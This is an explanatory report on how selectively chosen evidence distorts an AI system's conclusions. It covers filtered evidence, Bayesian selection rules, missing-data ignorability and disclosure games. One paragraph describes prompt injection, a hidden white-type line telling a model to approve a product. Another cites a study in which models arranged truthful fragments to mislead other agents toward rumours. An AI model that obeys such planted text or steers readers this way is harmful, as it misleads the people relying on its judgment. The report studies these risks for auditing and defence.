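# Auditing an AI system's conclusions when someone else chose its inputs

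## What it means to conclude from selected inputs

An AI system often has to draw conclusions from material that someone else chose. A hospital may ask it whether a folder of studies supports a treatment, or a regulator may ask whether a manufacturer's test results show that a machine is safe. If the selection favors one answer, the conclusion can be wrong even though every document is accurate and the reasoning is sound. Auditing the conclusion means testing whether the system would still reach it from other material, or from all the available material.

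An audit of this kind involves three parties. The *evaluator* is the person or organisation that chooses which inputs the AI system receives. The *model* is the AI system, which returns a conclusion based on those inputs. The *auditor* tests whether that conclusion holds, given that the evaluator chose the inputs. One organisation can have more than one of these roles, as when a company has a model review the company's test results and then checks the review. Some auditors can open the evaluator's files, while others have only what the model had.

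The *pool* is all the existing relevant evidence that the evaluator could have given the model. The *dossier* is the part of the pool that the model received. The *selection rule* is the procedure, stated or not, that determined which items went from the pool into the dossier, such as "every report from last year" or "whatever makes the product look good". An *omission* is an item in the pool that is not in the dossier, whether or not anyone left it out on purpose. A test that nobody ran is not an omission, because it was never in the pool.

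Suppose an evaluator has 20 independent test reports on a system, each recording a pass or a failure. The evaluator gives a model 10 of them, 9 passes and 1 failure, and asks whether at least 80% of all 20 are passes. The model answers yes. The 20 reports are the pool, the 10 given to the model are the dossier, and the 10 withheld are the omissions. The answer is correct only if at least 7 of the omissions are passes, and the dossier does not show how many are. The evaluator could have produced this dossier by drawing 10 reports at random or by deliberately withholding failures.

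The model could have replied that it lacked the information to say, but a firm answer is realistic. In the 2026 study *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, the model Nemotron committed to an answer in 99.2% of its responses to partial evidence.

### The dossier and the training

A large language model is a program that generates text. Its developers train a neural network on very large datasets, and the training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the network's units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these strengths weights. In the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next word of a document. The model's other source of information is its context, which *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines as all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response. The guide likens the context to a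 working memory and distinguishes it from the training text. A dossier reaches the model through the context.

An answer can therefore draw on the dossier, on information that training left in the weights, or on both. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) measured the influence of each source by finding which answers a model gave consistently without help, then supplying passages that agreed or disagreed with those answers. When told to disregard the passage and rely on its training, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, gave the expected answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. Training also influenced answers under the opposite instruction, to use only the passage. Accuracy was about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted the model's training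 than with passages that agreed with it.

Whether a model follows its training or the text it is given depends heavily on the set-up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept to their training in 47% of cases after the experimenters swapped names in a passage, with later work by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed a fluent contrary passage in 96% of cases. A wrong context can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports on questions that two models, from the Qwen and Llama families, answered correctly on their own. Given a wrong context and permission to use their own knowledge, the models answered 8.2% and 12.0% of these questions correctly.

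A model may reach a correct verdict without relying on the dossier, in which case the verdict is no evidence that the dossier was adequate. A poor dossier can also lead the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs may produce different outputs even at the setting that minimizes randomness. If an auditor changes the inputs once and the answer changes, chance alone may explain the difference.

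### Four questions about a conclusion

An auditor can ask four separate things about the model's conclusion:

1. Are the inputs true?
2. Does the conclusion follow from them?
3. Would it survive a different fair selection?
4. Would it survive the whole pool?

A conclusion follows from the inputs if they would justify it, assuming they fairly represent the pool they were chosen from. A selection is fair if its rule ignores which conclusion an item supports, as when the evaluator draws reports at random.

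An AI system can draw a conclusion from true inputs that doesn't follow from them. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had language models select truthful fragments about six news events and arrange them into social-media posts. Each arrangement was meant to lead a reader towards a rumour that no fragment established. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models that received the posts accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, about the siege of a café in Sydney, the posts reported hostages and a count of 13. The model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although nothing in the posts tied the number to the hostages. The evaluator's selection led the model towards this mistake, but an auditor could find it from the dossier alone.

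The same kind of mistake occurs when the dossier holds evidence on both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models claims to check against supplied evidence and allowed them to return "conflicting". For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence contained a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models returned "refutes", with a mean confidence of 0.96. Across 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four individual models picked a side on between 21.3% and 48.0%. Xu cautions that nobody has independently confirmed those labels. If they are right, fetching more documents would not have fixed these errors, because the models already had the evidence on both sides. The cherry-picking in Xu's title is done by the model, among documents it already has, whereas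 an evaluator selects the inputs before the model receives them.

Whether a conclusion would survive another selection, or the whole pool, depends on documents that the model never received. These two tests can also give different results. Suppose that 15 of the 20 reports in the example are passes. The right answer for the whole pool is no, since only 75% are passes, but exactly half of all possible draws of ten contain eight or more passes and so point to yes. An evaluator who selects fairly can therefore still hand over a misleading dossier by chance.

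Data from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 show how a conclusion can pass the first two tests and fail the others. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets after the seals, called O-rings, failed on a cold morning. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident printed two plots of earlier flights against temperature. The first shows only the flights on which O-rings suffered heat damage, and the second adds the flights without damage. According to the accompanying figures in the Los Angeles Times (1986), four of the 21 launches at 61 degrees Fahrenheit (16°C) or warmer showed damage, as did every launch below 61 degrees. Challenger launched at 36 degrees, 15 degrees colder than any launch before it.

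Suppose an evaluator gives a model the flights in the upper plot and asks whether cold weather makes damage more likely. Every entry is true. Damage occurred on both warm and cold days, so the model answers that the record shows no clear link with temperature. That would be a reasonable conclusion if those flights were representative of the shuttle's history. But across all the flights, damage occurred on about a fifth of the warmer launches and on all of the colder ones. A fair sample of all the flights would also tend to contradict the model's answer, because it would include undamaged launches, all of which took place at 61 degrees or above.

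No AI model was involved in the 1986 decision to launch Challenger, and selected data were only part of what went wrong. The Commission found that the decision rested on "incomplete and sometimes misleading information", but it also blamed a conflict between engineering data and management judgments, and a management structure that let safety problems bypass key managers.

### Selection and other ways to go wrong

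An auditor can expose a forged test report by checking it against its source, but selection can mislead even when every item in the dossier is true. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may not lie but may leave things out, and so mentions the box's blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, and omits any sign that suggests the box is empty. The discussion site LessWrong calls such material filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and notes that it can still be useful to a careful reader. Researchers who build software to detect misinformation also study this problem. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a line of work on news that deceives by omission, and tries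 to reconstruct the missing fact from other coverage.

Invented facts, usually called hallucinations, come from the model, not the evaluator. If the model in the running example cited an eleventh report that does not exist, an auditor could catch it by comparing the answer with the dossier. That comparison would not reveal material omitted from the dossier, since an answer can agree with every page the model received.

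A document can also contain a hidden instruction, such as a line in white type that tells the model to approve the product. This attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, gets the model to treat part of the evidence as a command. A dossier that contains no commands can still be one-sided, but the two problems do interact in practice. Sun and colleagues note that making a model follow its context more closely, to reduce bias from its training, could leave it more exposed to prompt injection.

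Developers and researchers measure models by scoring them on sets of questions, and a convenient set can make a model look better than it is. This report concerns a different kind of selection, in which someone chooses the evidence a model judges from. The two overlap when the dossier consists of test scores, because whoever chose the test questions also shaped the pool.

### Selection without bad intent

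An evaluator may leave material out without meaning to mislead anyone. Some of it may be confidential, such as patient records or trade secrets. A clerk may also send only the reports that are already digital, and not the paper ones, because they are easier to send.

Length limits have the same effect. Software often shortens documents to fit a model's context, which can remove the sentence that determines the answer. *SELD* (2026) uses the term "silent evidence loss" for cases where the key evidence disappears but the answer stays the same. In its example, a compressed guide no longer contains the sentence that settles whether the answer is "right" or "left". One model still answers "right" because that is its default, so comparing its answers before and after compression doesn't reveal the loss. A second model also answered "right" from the full guide, but it has a different default and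 answers "left" from the compressed one. An auditor who relied on the first model's unchanged answer would have approved a guide that was missing its most important evidence.

Retrieval systems look up documents in response to a query and place them in the model's context, so the search ranking determines which inputs the model sees. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a system for checking numerical claims that starts from up to 100 documents per claim. Some versions pass on only the three highest-scoring sentences, and when scores are based on shared words, a relevant sentence that uses different words may be missed.

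A model's answer depends a good deal on the mix of documents a search returns. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, with about nine web documents per question and the two sides nearly balanced. Overall, four models changed their initial answer on 10.4% to 21.5% of the questions. When Naphade supplied only documents that opposed the initial answer, the models changed it on 62.9% to 67.6%. The models are small or older, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

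In an evidence review, a model summarises studies that a search strategy and inclusion criteria have already narrowed down. When one model grades another, the evaluator decides which answers the grading model receives and which reference answer or source text goes with them. When a model reviews a safety report, the developer has usually chosen which tests to describe, and outsiders can't easily see the wider pool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers evaluate and safeguard most advanced models, particularly those companies use only internally.

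## How the selection rule changes what evidence is worth

Five passing test reports can be good evidence that a system is sound, or no evidence, depending on how the evaluator picked them. Anyone who knows the selection rule can calculate the difference. The calculation rests on a principle philosophers worked out for the simpler problem of why a person should use all the evidence they have.

### The requirement of total evidence

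The probability of a hypothesis depends on the evidence one considers. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, discusses an example that the logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Somebody then notices a mark on the back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the chance is now 1/5. Each figure is correct for the evidence behind it, but nobody who had seen the mark would use 3/13 to place a bet.

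The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the requirement of total evidence in *On the application of inductive logic* (1947). Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* describes it as the principle that people should base their degrees of belief on all of their evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, that means all the relevant evidence available to the scientist, or to the scientific community, at the time. A model that weighs every page of its dossier can therefore satisfy the requirement even if the evaluator withholds half the pool. But if the model knows something about how the evaluator chose the pages, that knowledge is part of its evidence too.

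In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence should be any better. His example was a bet on a racehorse called Eclipse. One probability that Eclipse will win is based only on its having a champion jockey, and another is based on the jockey and much else. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both are correct.

The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. He considered someone who has to choose an act and can first make an observation that costs nothing. Write f(a, k) for the part of act a's expected value that comes from cases where the observation has outcome k. Then:

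- the best expected value without looking is the maximum over a of Σₖ f(a, k);
- the expected value of looking first is Σₖ of the maximum over a of f(a, k).

The expected utility of choosing after looking is never smaller than that of choosing without looking, because someone who looks can pick a different act for each outcome and can always fall back on the act they would have chosen anyway. Good's proof concerns new evidence, whereas Carnap's requirement concerns evidence a person already has. Good applied his proof to existing evidence by treating it as a record, so that consulting the record counts as a free observation.

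In *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, Suppes objected to the requirement to use all the evidence. He pointed out that many working statistical procedures leave out some of the data because using all of it would be too unwieldy, and that deductive logic has no such requirement. The first point is a fair defence of shortcuts that save a lot of work, but not of ignoring the selection rule when a reader knows the rule and accounting for it would change the answer.

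### Being shown a fact

Someone who is told a fact also learns that the speaker chose to report it. Yudkowsky illustrates why this matters with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the report multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 8, because each head doubles them. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the ten results together divide the odds by 16.

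Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, make the same point with three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. Suppose a knows that the jailer avoids naming c whenever possible. If the jailer names c anyway, b must be the one who lives, because otherwise the jailer would have named b. Prisoner a now knows that he will die too, which doesn't follow from the fact that c will die.

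Bayes' rule handles both examples. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. When someone else selects the evidence, the ratio has to use the probabilities of being shown that evidence, which can be quite different from the probabilities of the evidence itself.

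The Monty Hall problem shows that the value of evidence depends on how it was selected. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, with goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Whether the contestant should switch to door 2 depends on how the host decides which door to open.

| Host's rule | Chance of this event if the car is behind door 1 | Chance if it is behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
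|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an unpicked door with a goat, at random if there are two | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or door 3 at random, even if it reveals the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always opens door 3, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door with a goat only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

There is a goat behind door 3 in every row. Most people who pose the puzzle intend the first rule, yet many of them still answer 1/2. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, trace that answer to a procedure that crosses out door 3 and rescales the probabilities of the other two doors. The procedure risks breaking Carnap's requirement because it does not account for whether the host's action was more likely under one remaining hypothesis than the other. It gives the correct answer under the second rule, but only by luck. Similarly, a model that treats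 every dossier as a random draw will be right whenever the draw happens to be random.

### What five passes are worth

The running example illustrates how large the effect can be. The pool still contains 20 test reports, but the model now has to judge whether the system is sound. Each test passes with probability 0.9 if the system is sound and 0.6 if it is not, independently of the other tests. A single pass is therefore 1.5 times as likely from a sound system as from an unsound one.

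Suppose the evaluator draws five reports at random and all five are passes. The likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A reader who began at even odds should now put the probability that the system is sound at about 88%.

Another evaluator has decided to show five passes whenever the pool contains that many. The reader gets the same five reports, but the probability of getting them is the probability that at least five of the 20 tests pass. That probability is almost exactly 1 for a sound system and 0.9997 for an unsound one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.0 and the reader should stay at even odds.

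If this evaluator's target is fifteen passes, the dossier is much harder to fill. A sound system passes at least fifteen tests with probability 0.989 and an unsound one with probability 0.126, a ratio of about 7.9. A reader who mistook the fifteen reports for a random draw would calculate the ratio as 1.5¹⁵, or about 438.

| Passes shown | Likelihood ratio if drawn at random | Likelihood ratio if shown whenever the pool has that many |
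|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 438 | 7.9 |
| 18 | 1,478 | 187 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3,325 |

Fifteen hand-picked passes provide about as much evidence as five random ones. The two columns agree at 20 because the evaluator has no results left to withhold.

The size of the pool matters as much as the rule. If the evaluator had run 40 tests, almost any unsound system would have passed fifteen of them, and the fifteen reports would be worth about 1.0. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) gives a more extreme case. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time still produces about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. If the listener wrongly thinks the reporter is impartial, the reporter could use those tails to make the coin look heavily biased towards tails without lying.

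A reader who gets the selection rule wrong can end up worse off than one who reads nothing. Suppose that approving a sound system has a value of 1, approving an unsound one has a value of −2, and rejecting either has a value of 0. If the system is equally likely to be sound or unsound, approving has an expected value of −0.5, so the best choice is to reject. After seeing five hand-picked passes, a reader who assumes they were chosen at random puts the chance of soundness at 88%, expects to gain about 0.65, and approves. The true expected value of approving is still −0.5. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the observer knows how likely each outcome is under each hypothesis. When someone else chooses the evidence, those likelihoods depend on the selection rule.

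### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's clever arguer, the hired seller of a box that may contain a diamond, is the case where the rule is as unfavorable as honesty allows. The argument that such a seller's speech is no evidence has five steps:

1. The arguer settles on the conclusion before looking at the boxes, according to which owner pays more.
2. The arguer reports only true signs, and only those that favor the conclusion.
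3. There are so many signs that the arguer can make a good case for either box, wherever the diamond is.
4. A buyer is therefore just as likely to hear a good case for an empty box as for the box with the diamond.
5. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1.

If all of this holds, the speech shows which owner paid more and leaves the odds on the diamond where they were.

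The usual objection is to the third step. Even a skilled arguer who is willing to leave things out often struggles to make a convincing case for a false claim. A prosecutor who produces ten named eyewitnesses and camera footage has given strong evidence of guilt, because prosecutors can seldom assemble such a case against an innocent person. On this view, a one-sided argument still counts as evidence, though usually weak evidence.

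With 20 tests, which side is right depends on how many passes the evaluator needs. An evaluator who needs five can find them for nearly any system, so the third step holds and the five reports are worthless. If the evaluator needs fifteen, they can find them for only about one unsound system in eight, so the third step fails and the reply is correct. The dossier's value as evidence depends on how hard it would have been to fill if the conclusion were false. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, "g", proposes a similar test, comparing the arguer's case with the one you would expect from that arguer if the evidence were evenly balanced. Your confidence should rise if the actual case is stronger than expected and fall if it is weaker.

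A weak argument can therefore count against its own conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* reaches the same result with a statistical model in which the source censors some of the arguments. The effect depends on the source having shown its best material, so that the absence of anything stronger is evidence that nothing stronger exists. If the evaluator who showed fifteen passes would have shown a sixteenth if there had been one, the ratio falls from 7.9 to about 0.4.

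Yudkowsky warns against using the clever arguer as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who knows a dispute well has probably already heard the best evidence for their own side, and has no reason to imagine that the speaker is hiding more of it. Selected evidence is most dangerous to a newcomer who hears only one side. Courts reduce this danger by letting two opposed parties present evidence, so that someone has a motive to bring up each relevant fact. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but less well when there are many.

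### When selection can be ignored

Sometimes a reader can leave the selection rule out of the calculation and still get the right answer. Statisticians then call the selection ignorable. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian analysis may ignore the process that made data go missing:

- The missing data are *missing at random*. Given the data that the analyst has, the chance of losing the rest does not depend on what the missing items contain.
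- The parameter of the missing-data process is *distinct* from the one under study. Information about how the data went missing says nothing in advance about the quantity of interest.

The first condition allows a rule to depend on results, as long as those results are in the dossier. Suppose the evaluator sends reports in order of date and stops after the first failure. The model receives four passes and a failure. The failure is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times as likely from a sound system as from an unsound one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁴ × 0.25, or about 1.3. The ratio would be the same if the evaluator had planned to send exactly five reports, so the selection is ignorable. If the evaluator instead removes the failure before sending the dossier, the model receives four passes and would calculate about 5.1 if it ignored the selection. The correct ratio is still 1.3. This selection is not ignorable,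 because the evaluator's decision to stop depended on a result missing from the dossier.

The second condition can fail even when the first holds. For example, manufacturers might lose reports regardless of their contents. If careless manufacturers lose more reports and also build worse systems, the number of missing reports is evidence about the system.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) analyses a practical case that satisfies the requirement. An insurer cannot investigate every claim, so it uses the results of earlier checks to decide which claims to check next. The claims it picks are far from a random sample, but the quantity it wants to estimate affects the selection only through results it already has. The selection probabilities therefore cancel in Bayes' rule, and the insurer can update its estimate as if it had drawn the claims independently.

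Rubin's conditions are stricter for methods that judge a result by how often it would occur in repeated samples. These methods also require the data to be "observed at random", so the selection cannot depend on the visible results either. The evaluator who stops after the first failure would meet the Bayesian conditions but not this one.

Bayesian statisticians have sometimes claimed that they never need to adjust for selection, which *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes as the predominant view until recent years. They argue that a Bayesian has already taken all the data into account, so it doesn't matter whether the analyst chose a quantity in advance or after seeing the results. The statistician Philip Dawid found this odd, since Bayesian answers often match non-Bayesian ones that everyone agrees are invalid under selection. The argument applies to a reader who has all 20 test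 reports and then looks closely at the five best, but not to a model that received only those five, because its calculation never included the other fifteen.

Ignorability is also less common than its formal definition might suggest. Grünwald and Halpern examine a version of the condition called coarsening at random, which applies when someone reveals only that the truth lies in some set. A listener may ignore how the speaker chose the set only if the speaker was equally likely to reveal it whichever member of the set was true. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple example where this fails. Someone rolls a fair die and truthfully announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", tossing a coin to choose if both are true. After the first announcement, the chance of a 3 is 1/6, rather than the 1/4 you would get by ignoring how the announcement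 was chosen, because a roll of 1 always leads to that announcement and a roll of 3 does so only half the time.

No rule for choosing between these two announcements would satisfy the condition, because they overlap, which gives the speaker a choice. If the possible announcements never overlap, the condition holds automatically. An evaluator can usually assemble many truthful dossiers from the same pool, so an auditor should have a specific reason before treating the selection as ignorable.

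### When nobody knows the rule

An auditor often has to judge a dossier without knowing how the evaluator compiled it. The auditor can then assign a probability to each rule the evaluator might have used. Manfredotti and Viappiani do this for the Monty Hall problem, assigning subjective probabilities to the ways the host might behave.

For the five passes, suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the evaluator drew reports at random or showed five passes on purpose, and that the rule has nothing to do with whether the system is sound. The probability of seeing five passes is the average over the two rules:

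- if the system is sound, (0.590 + 1.000) / 2 = 0.795;
- if it is unsound, (0.078 + 1.000) / 2 = 0.539.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, much lower than 4.3, the midpoint between 7.6 and 1.0, because the dossier is also evidence about the selection rule. Random draws often include a failure, whereas the selective evaluator nearly always produces five passes. If the system was as likely to be sound as not, an auditor who began at even odds on the rule should now be about 75% sure that the evaluator chose the passes deliberately. Even a 10% prior probability of deliberate selection lowers the ratio to about 3.7, half of what a random draw would give.

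These results depend on the prior over rules, which an auditor may have no good basis for choosing. Van Ommen and colleagues instead propose a worst-case approach. They model the situation as a game in which one player chooses what to reveal to make prediction as hard as possible, and the other picks probabilities that limit the expected loss. For the die, after the announcement "1, 2, 3 or 4", a standard way of scoring predictions leads to probabilities of 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. These probabilities hedge against a speaker who always makes that announcement when both possible announcements are true, and against one who never does.

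The authors acknowledge that such opponents are rare. A company, for example, may be trying to make its performance look good rather than to be as uninformative as possible. They defend the method as a precaution for someone who doesn't want to make assumptions about the rule, and show that it is equivalent to a particular prior over rules. The method still requires a list of everything the speaker could have revealed, and in some problems the best probabilities depend on how one scores the predictions.

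Such a list can be hard to draw up. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle about a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin. Her headquarters radios her the odds that she is in a particular area if she is in enemy territory. Before the call, she could hardly have listed all the messages headquarters might send, or the conditions under which it would send each one. An auditor who opens a dossier faces much the same difficulty.

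Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that there is also a limit in principle. His argument concerns an ideal listener who takes account of how a speaker selects true statements. In outline, it assumes four things about the listener:

- A computer program could calculate the listener's probabilities.
- The listener is certain that the speaker tells the truth.
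- The listener gives some probability to every rule that a program could follow in choosing what to say.
- The listener's beliefs are at least minimally consistent, so that they never include both a statement and its negation.

One possible speaker recites theorems of arithmetic and would eventually reach any given theorem. If the listener supposes that this is the speaker, they must believe every theorem and reject every statement that a theorem contradicts. A program that could calculate these beliefs could also separate all the provable statements of arithmetic from all the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do that, so no listener can meet all four conditions.

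The third condition is the easiest for an auditor to give up. With two candidate rules, as in the calculation above, the arithmetic takes a few lines, and ten rules would not be much harder. But the evaluator may have used a rule that is not among the candidates. An auditor who can't defend any list of candidates can instead calculate how much omitted evidence would reverse the conclusion, which does not require knowing the rule.

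## What can be inferred from evidence that was not shown

An auditor who does not know the selection rule may still know what the evaluator wants. A manufacturer that submits test results usually hopes for approval, so a result it leaves out is more likely to be bad than good. Game theorists have worked out how much a reader can infer this way. In their models, a *sender* holds the evidence and decides what to reveal, and a *receiver* judges from what the sender reveals. When an AI system assesses a dossier, the evaluator is the sender and the AI system is the receiver.

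### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a sender may gain nothing by hiding evidence. Suppose a product has a grade from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with each grade equally likely, and the seller has a certificate that proves the grade. The seller can show or withhold the certificate but cannot forge one. The buyer wants to estimate the grade accurately, and the seller wants the estimate to be high.

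1. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would estimate 2.5, the average of the four grades. A seller with grade 4 would do better to show the certificate.
2. Once those sellers disclose, silence means grade 1, 2 or 3. The average is now 2, so a seller with grade 3 would also do better to disclose.
3. Silence then means grade 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a seller with grade 2 discloses too.
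4. Only grade 1 remains, and the buyer takes silence to mean grade 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. The buyer ends up knowing every grade, including the worst, which no seller has to prove. Nobody has to go through the steps in real time, because the buyer can work them out beforehand and the seller can expect this. The buyer has to be sceptical, which here means assuming the worst grade the seller has not ruled out. Courts sometimes draw a similar conclusion, called an adverse inference, when a party fails to produce evidence.

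The same reasoning lies behind the earlier example in which fifteen passes out of 20 counted against a system.

### Why silence can stay ambiguous

The argument assumes that disclosure is free and that the buyer is sceptical, can verify what the seller reveals, and knows the seller has a certificate. In practice these assumptions often fail. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) points out that checking costs money and that buyers cannot check some attributes. If sellers could claim any grade without proof, they would all claim grade 4, and buyers would learn nothing from the claim.

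A cost of disclosure can also stop the unravelling. Suppose that showing the certificate costs the seller as much as losing 0.75 of a grade. If sellers with grades 1 and 2 both keep quiet, the buyer estimates 1.5. A seller with grade 2 would get only 1.25 by disclosing, so they keep quiet. Full disclosure remains possible at this cost, but it is no longer the only stable outcome.

Ronald Dye examined the third assumption in 1985. Suppose only half of all sellers have had their product graded, and the buyer cannot tell which ones. Sellers without a certificate are silent because they have nothing to show, and their products average 2.5. If sellers with grades 1 and 2 hide among them, the buyer's best estimate after silence is

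(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1.5) / 0.75 ≈ 2.17.

The average grade of sellers who show no certificate is above 2, so a seller with grade 2 does not disclose, while sellers with grades 3 and 4 do. The seller with grade 2 has a reason to disclose only if more than two-thirds of sellers have certificates. The seller with grade 1 never discloses.

When a test is missing from the dossier, an auditor needs to know whether anybody ran it. If nobody did, the evaluator was not hiding a result. The omission is much stronger evidence if the auditor can show that the evaluator had the result.

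The buyer's scepticism matters even when the other assumptions hold. A buyer who infers nothing from a seller's silence will estimate the grade at 2.5, so sellers with grades 1 and 2 will both keep quiet. Their products average 1.5, so the buyer overestimates them by one grade on average. A buyer who has never heard of the grading scheme will do no better, because scepticism requires some idea of what the seller could have shown.

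### Showing the best part of a sample

A sender who can submit only a few results will choose the best ones, which can help the receiver. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares *n* results drawn at random with the *n* highest from a larger set of *k*, when the receiver knows how the sender chose them.

Suppose an evaluator runs a noisy performance test ten times and reports only the best score. A sound system scores two standard deviations higher on average than an unsound one. The receiver approves any system whose reported score is above a cutoff, which the receiver sets so that 5% of unsound systems pass. The percentages below are the shares of sound systems that the receiver would wrongly reject.

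| Distribution of the noise | One random score | Best of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 3.5% |
| Exponential | 63% | 68% |

Normal noise has thin tails, so the best of ten scores varies less between sets of runs than a single score does. Its standard deviation is 0.59, compared with 1 for a single score. A receiver who raises the cutoff to allow for the upward shift therefore gets a more precise measurement. With exponential noise, most scores lie near a floor but a few are far above it. The best of ten often comes from that long tail, and its standard deviation is 1.24, so selection makes the measurement less precise.

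Di Tillio and colleagues derived a general condition for a single reported score with additive noise. If F is the probability that the noise is at most a given value, a larger *k* always helps the receiver when the logarithm of −log F is concave, and always hurts when it is convex. The Gumbel distribution lies on the boundary, where selection makes no difference. With normal noise, the best of *k* scores reveals the true value almost exactly as *k* grows without limit. But truncation, a form of selection in which the receiver sees only results above a fixed threshold, hurts the receiver under the same noise.

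The receiver benefits from the selection only if they know about it. Di Tillio and colleagues call such selection "anticipated" in a 2018 version of the paper. A receiver who mistook the best of ten scores for the score from a single run, and used the single-run cutoff, would approve 40% of unsound systems instead of 5%. An auditor who receives a best score therefore needs to know how many runs it came from.

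Pass-or-fail reports, like those in the running example, differ from these scores because no result is better than a pass and nearly any system can produce a few passes.

If the evaluator can submit as many results as they like and cannot commit to holding any back, unravelling applies again and the receiver gets all *k*. The receiver may not want to pay for that many. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a receiver can sometimes do better by limiting how many results the evaluator may submit, because the best few contain much of the information in the rest.

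### Senders who want opposite things

A receiver who is not sceptical can still reach the right answer if somebody else has a reason to supply what the sender omits. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts studied when competition between senders achieves this. Suppose that the seller and a rival both know the product's grade and can prove it. The seller gains by proving the grade if the buyer's estimate is too low, and the rival gains by proving it if the estimate is too high, so one of them always has a reason to correct a wrong estimate. The buyer does not need to know what either party wants or infer anything from silence.

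The result has demanding conditions. The parties must have the relevant evidence and be able to prove it, and the receiver must recognise a proof. The parties' interests must also conflict in such a way that, for every wrong decision the receiver might make, at least one party prefers the decision that the full evidence supports.

Rivalry between two parties does not guarantee that either will want to disclose missing evidence. An airline and an aircraft manufacturer may blame each other for a crash, but if both would rather blame a dead pilot, neither has a reason to produce evidence that clears the pilot. Similarly, if two evaluators both want a product approved, neither has a reason to include evidence against it in their dossier. Debate between AI models, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, also relies on the two sides having conflicting interests.

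Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between senders may be unnecessary if the receiver is sceptical and knows both what the sender wants and which facts matter. Senders with opposing interests are therefore most useful when the receiver lacks that knowledge or fails to reason from it.

### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory. A sender sees a secret number and can reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later experiment that builds on this one, uses whole numbers from 1 to 5, which can represent the quality of a product. If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed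 silent. A receiver who inferred nothing from the silence would guess 3.

In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. In the first version of the paper, Jin and colleagues report that receivers underestimated how bad the withheld numbers were, and that senders generally took advantage of this. Receivers drew better conclusions when the experimenters told them how often senders disclosed each number.

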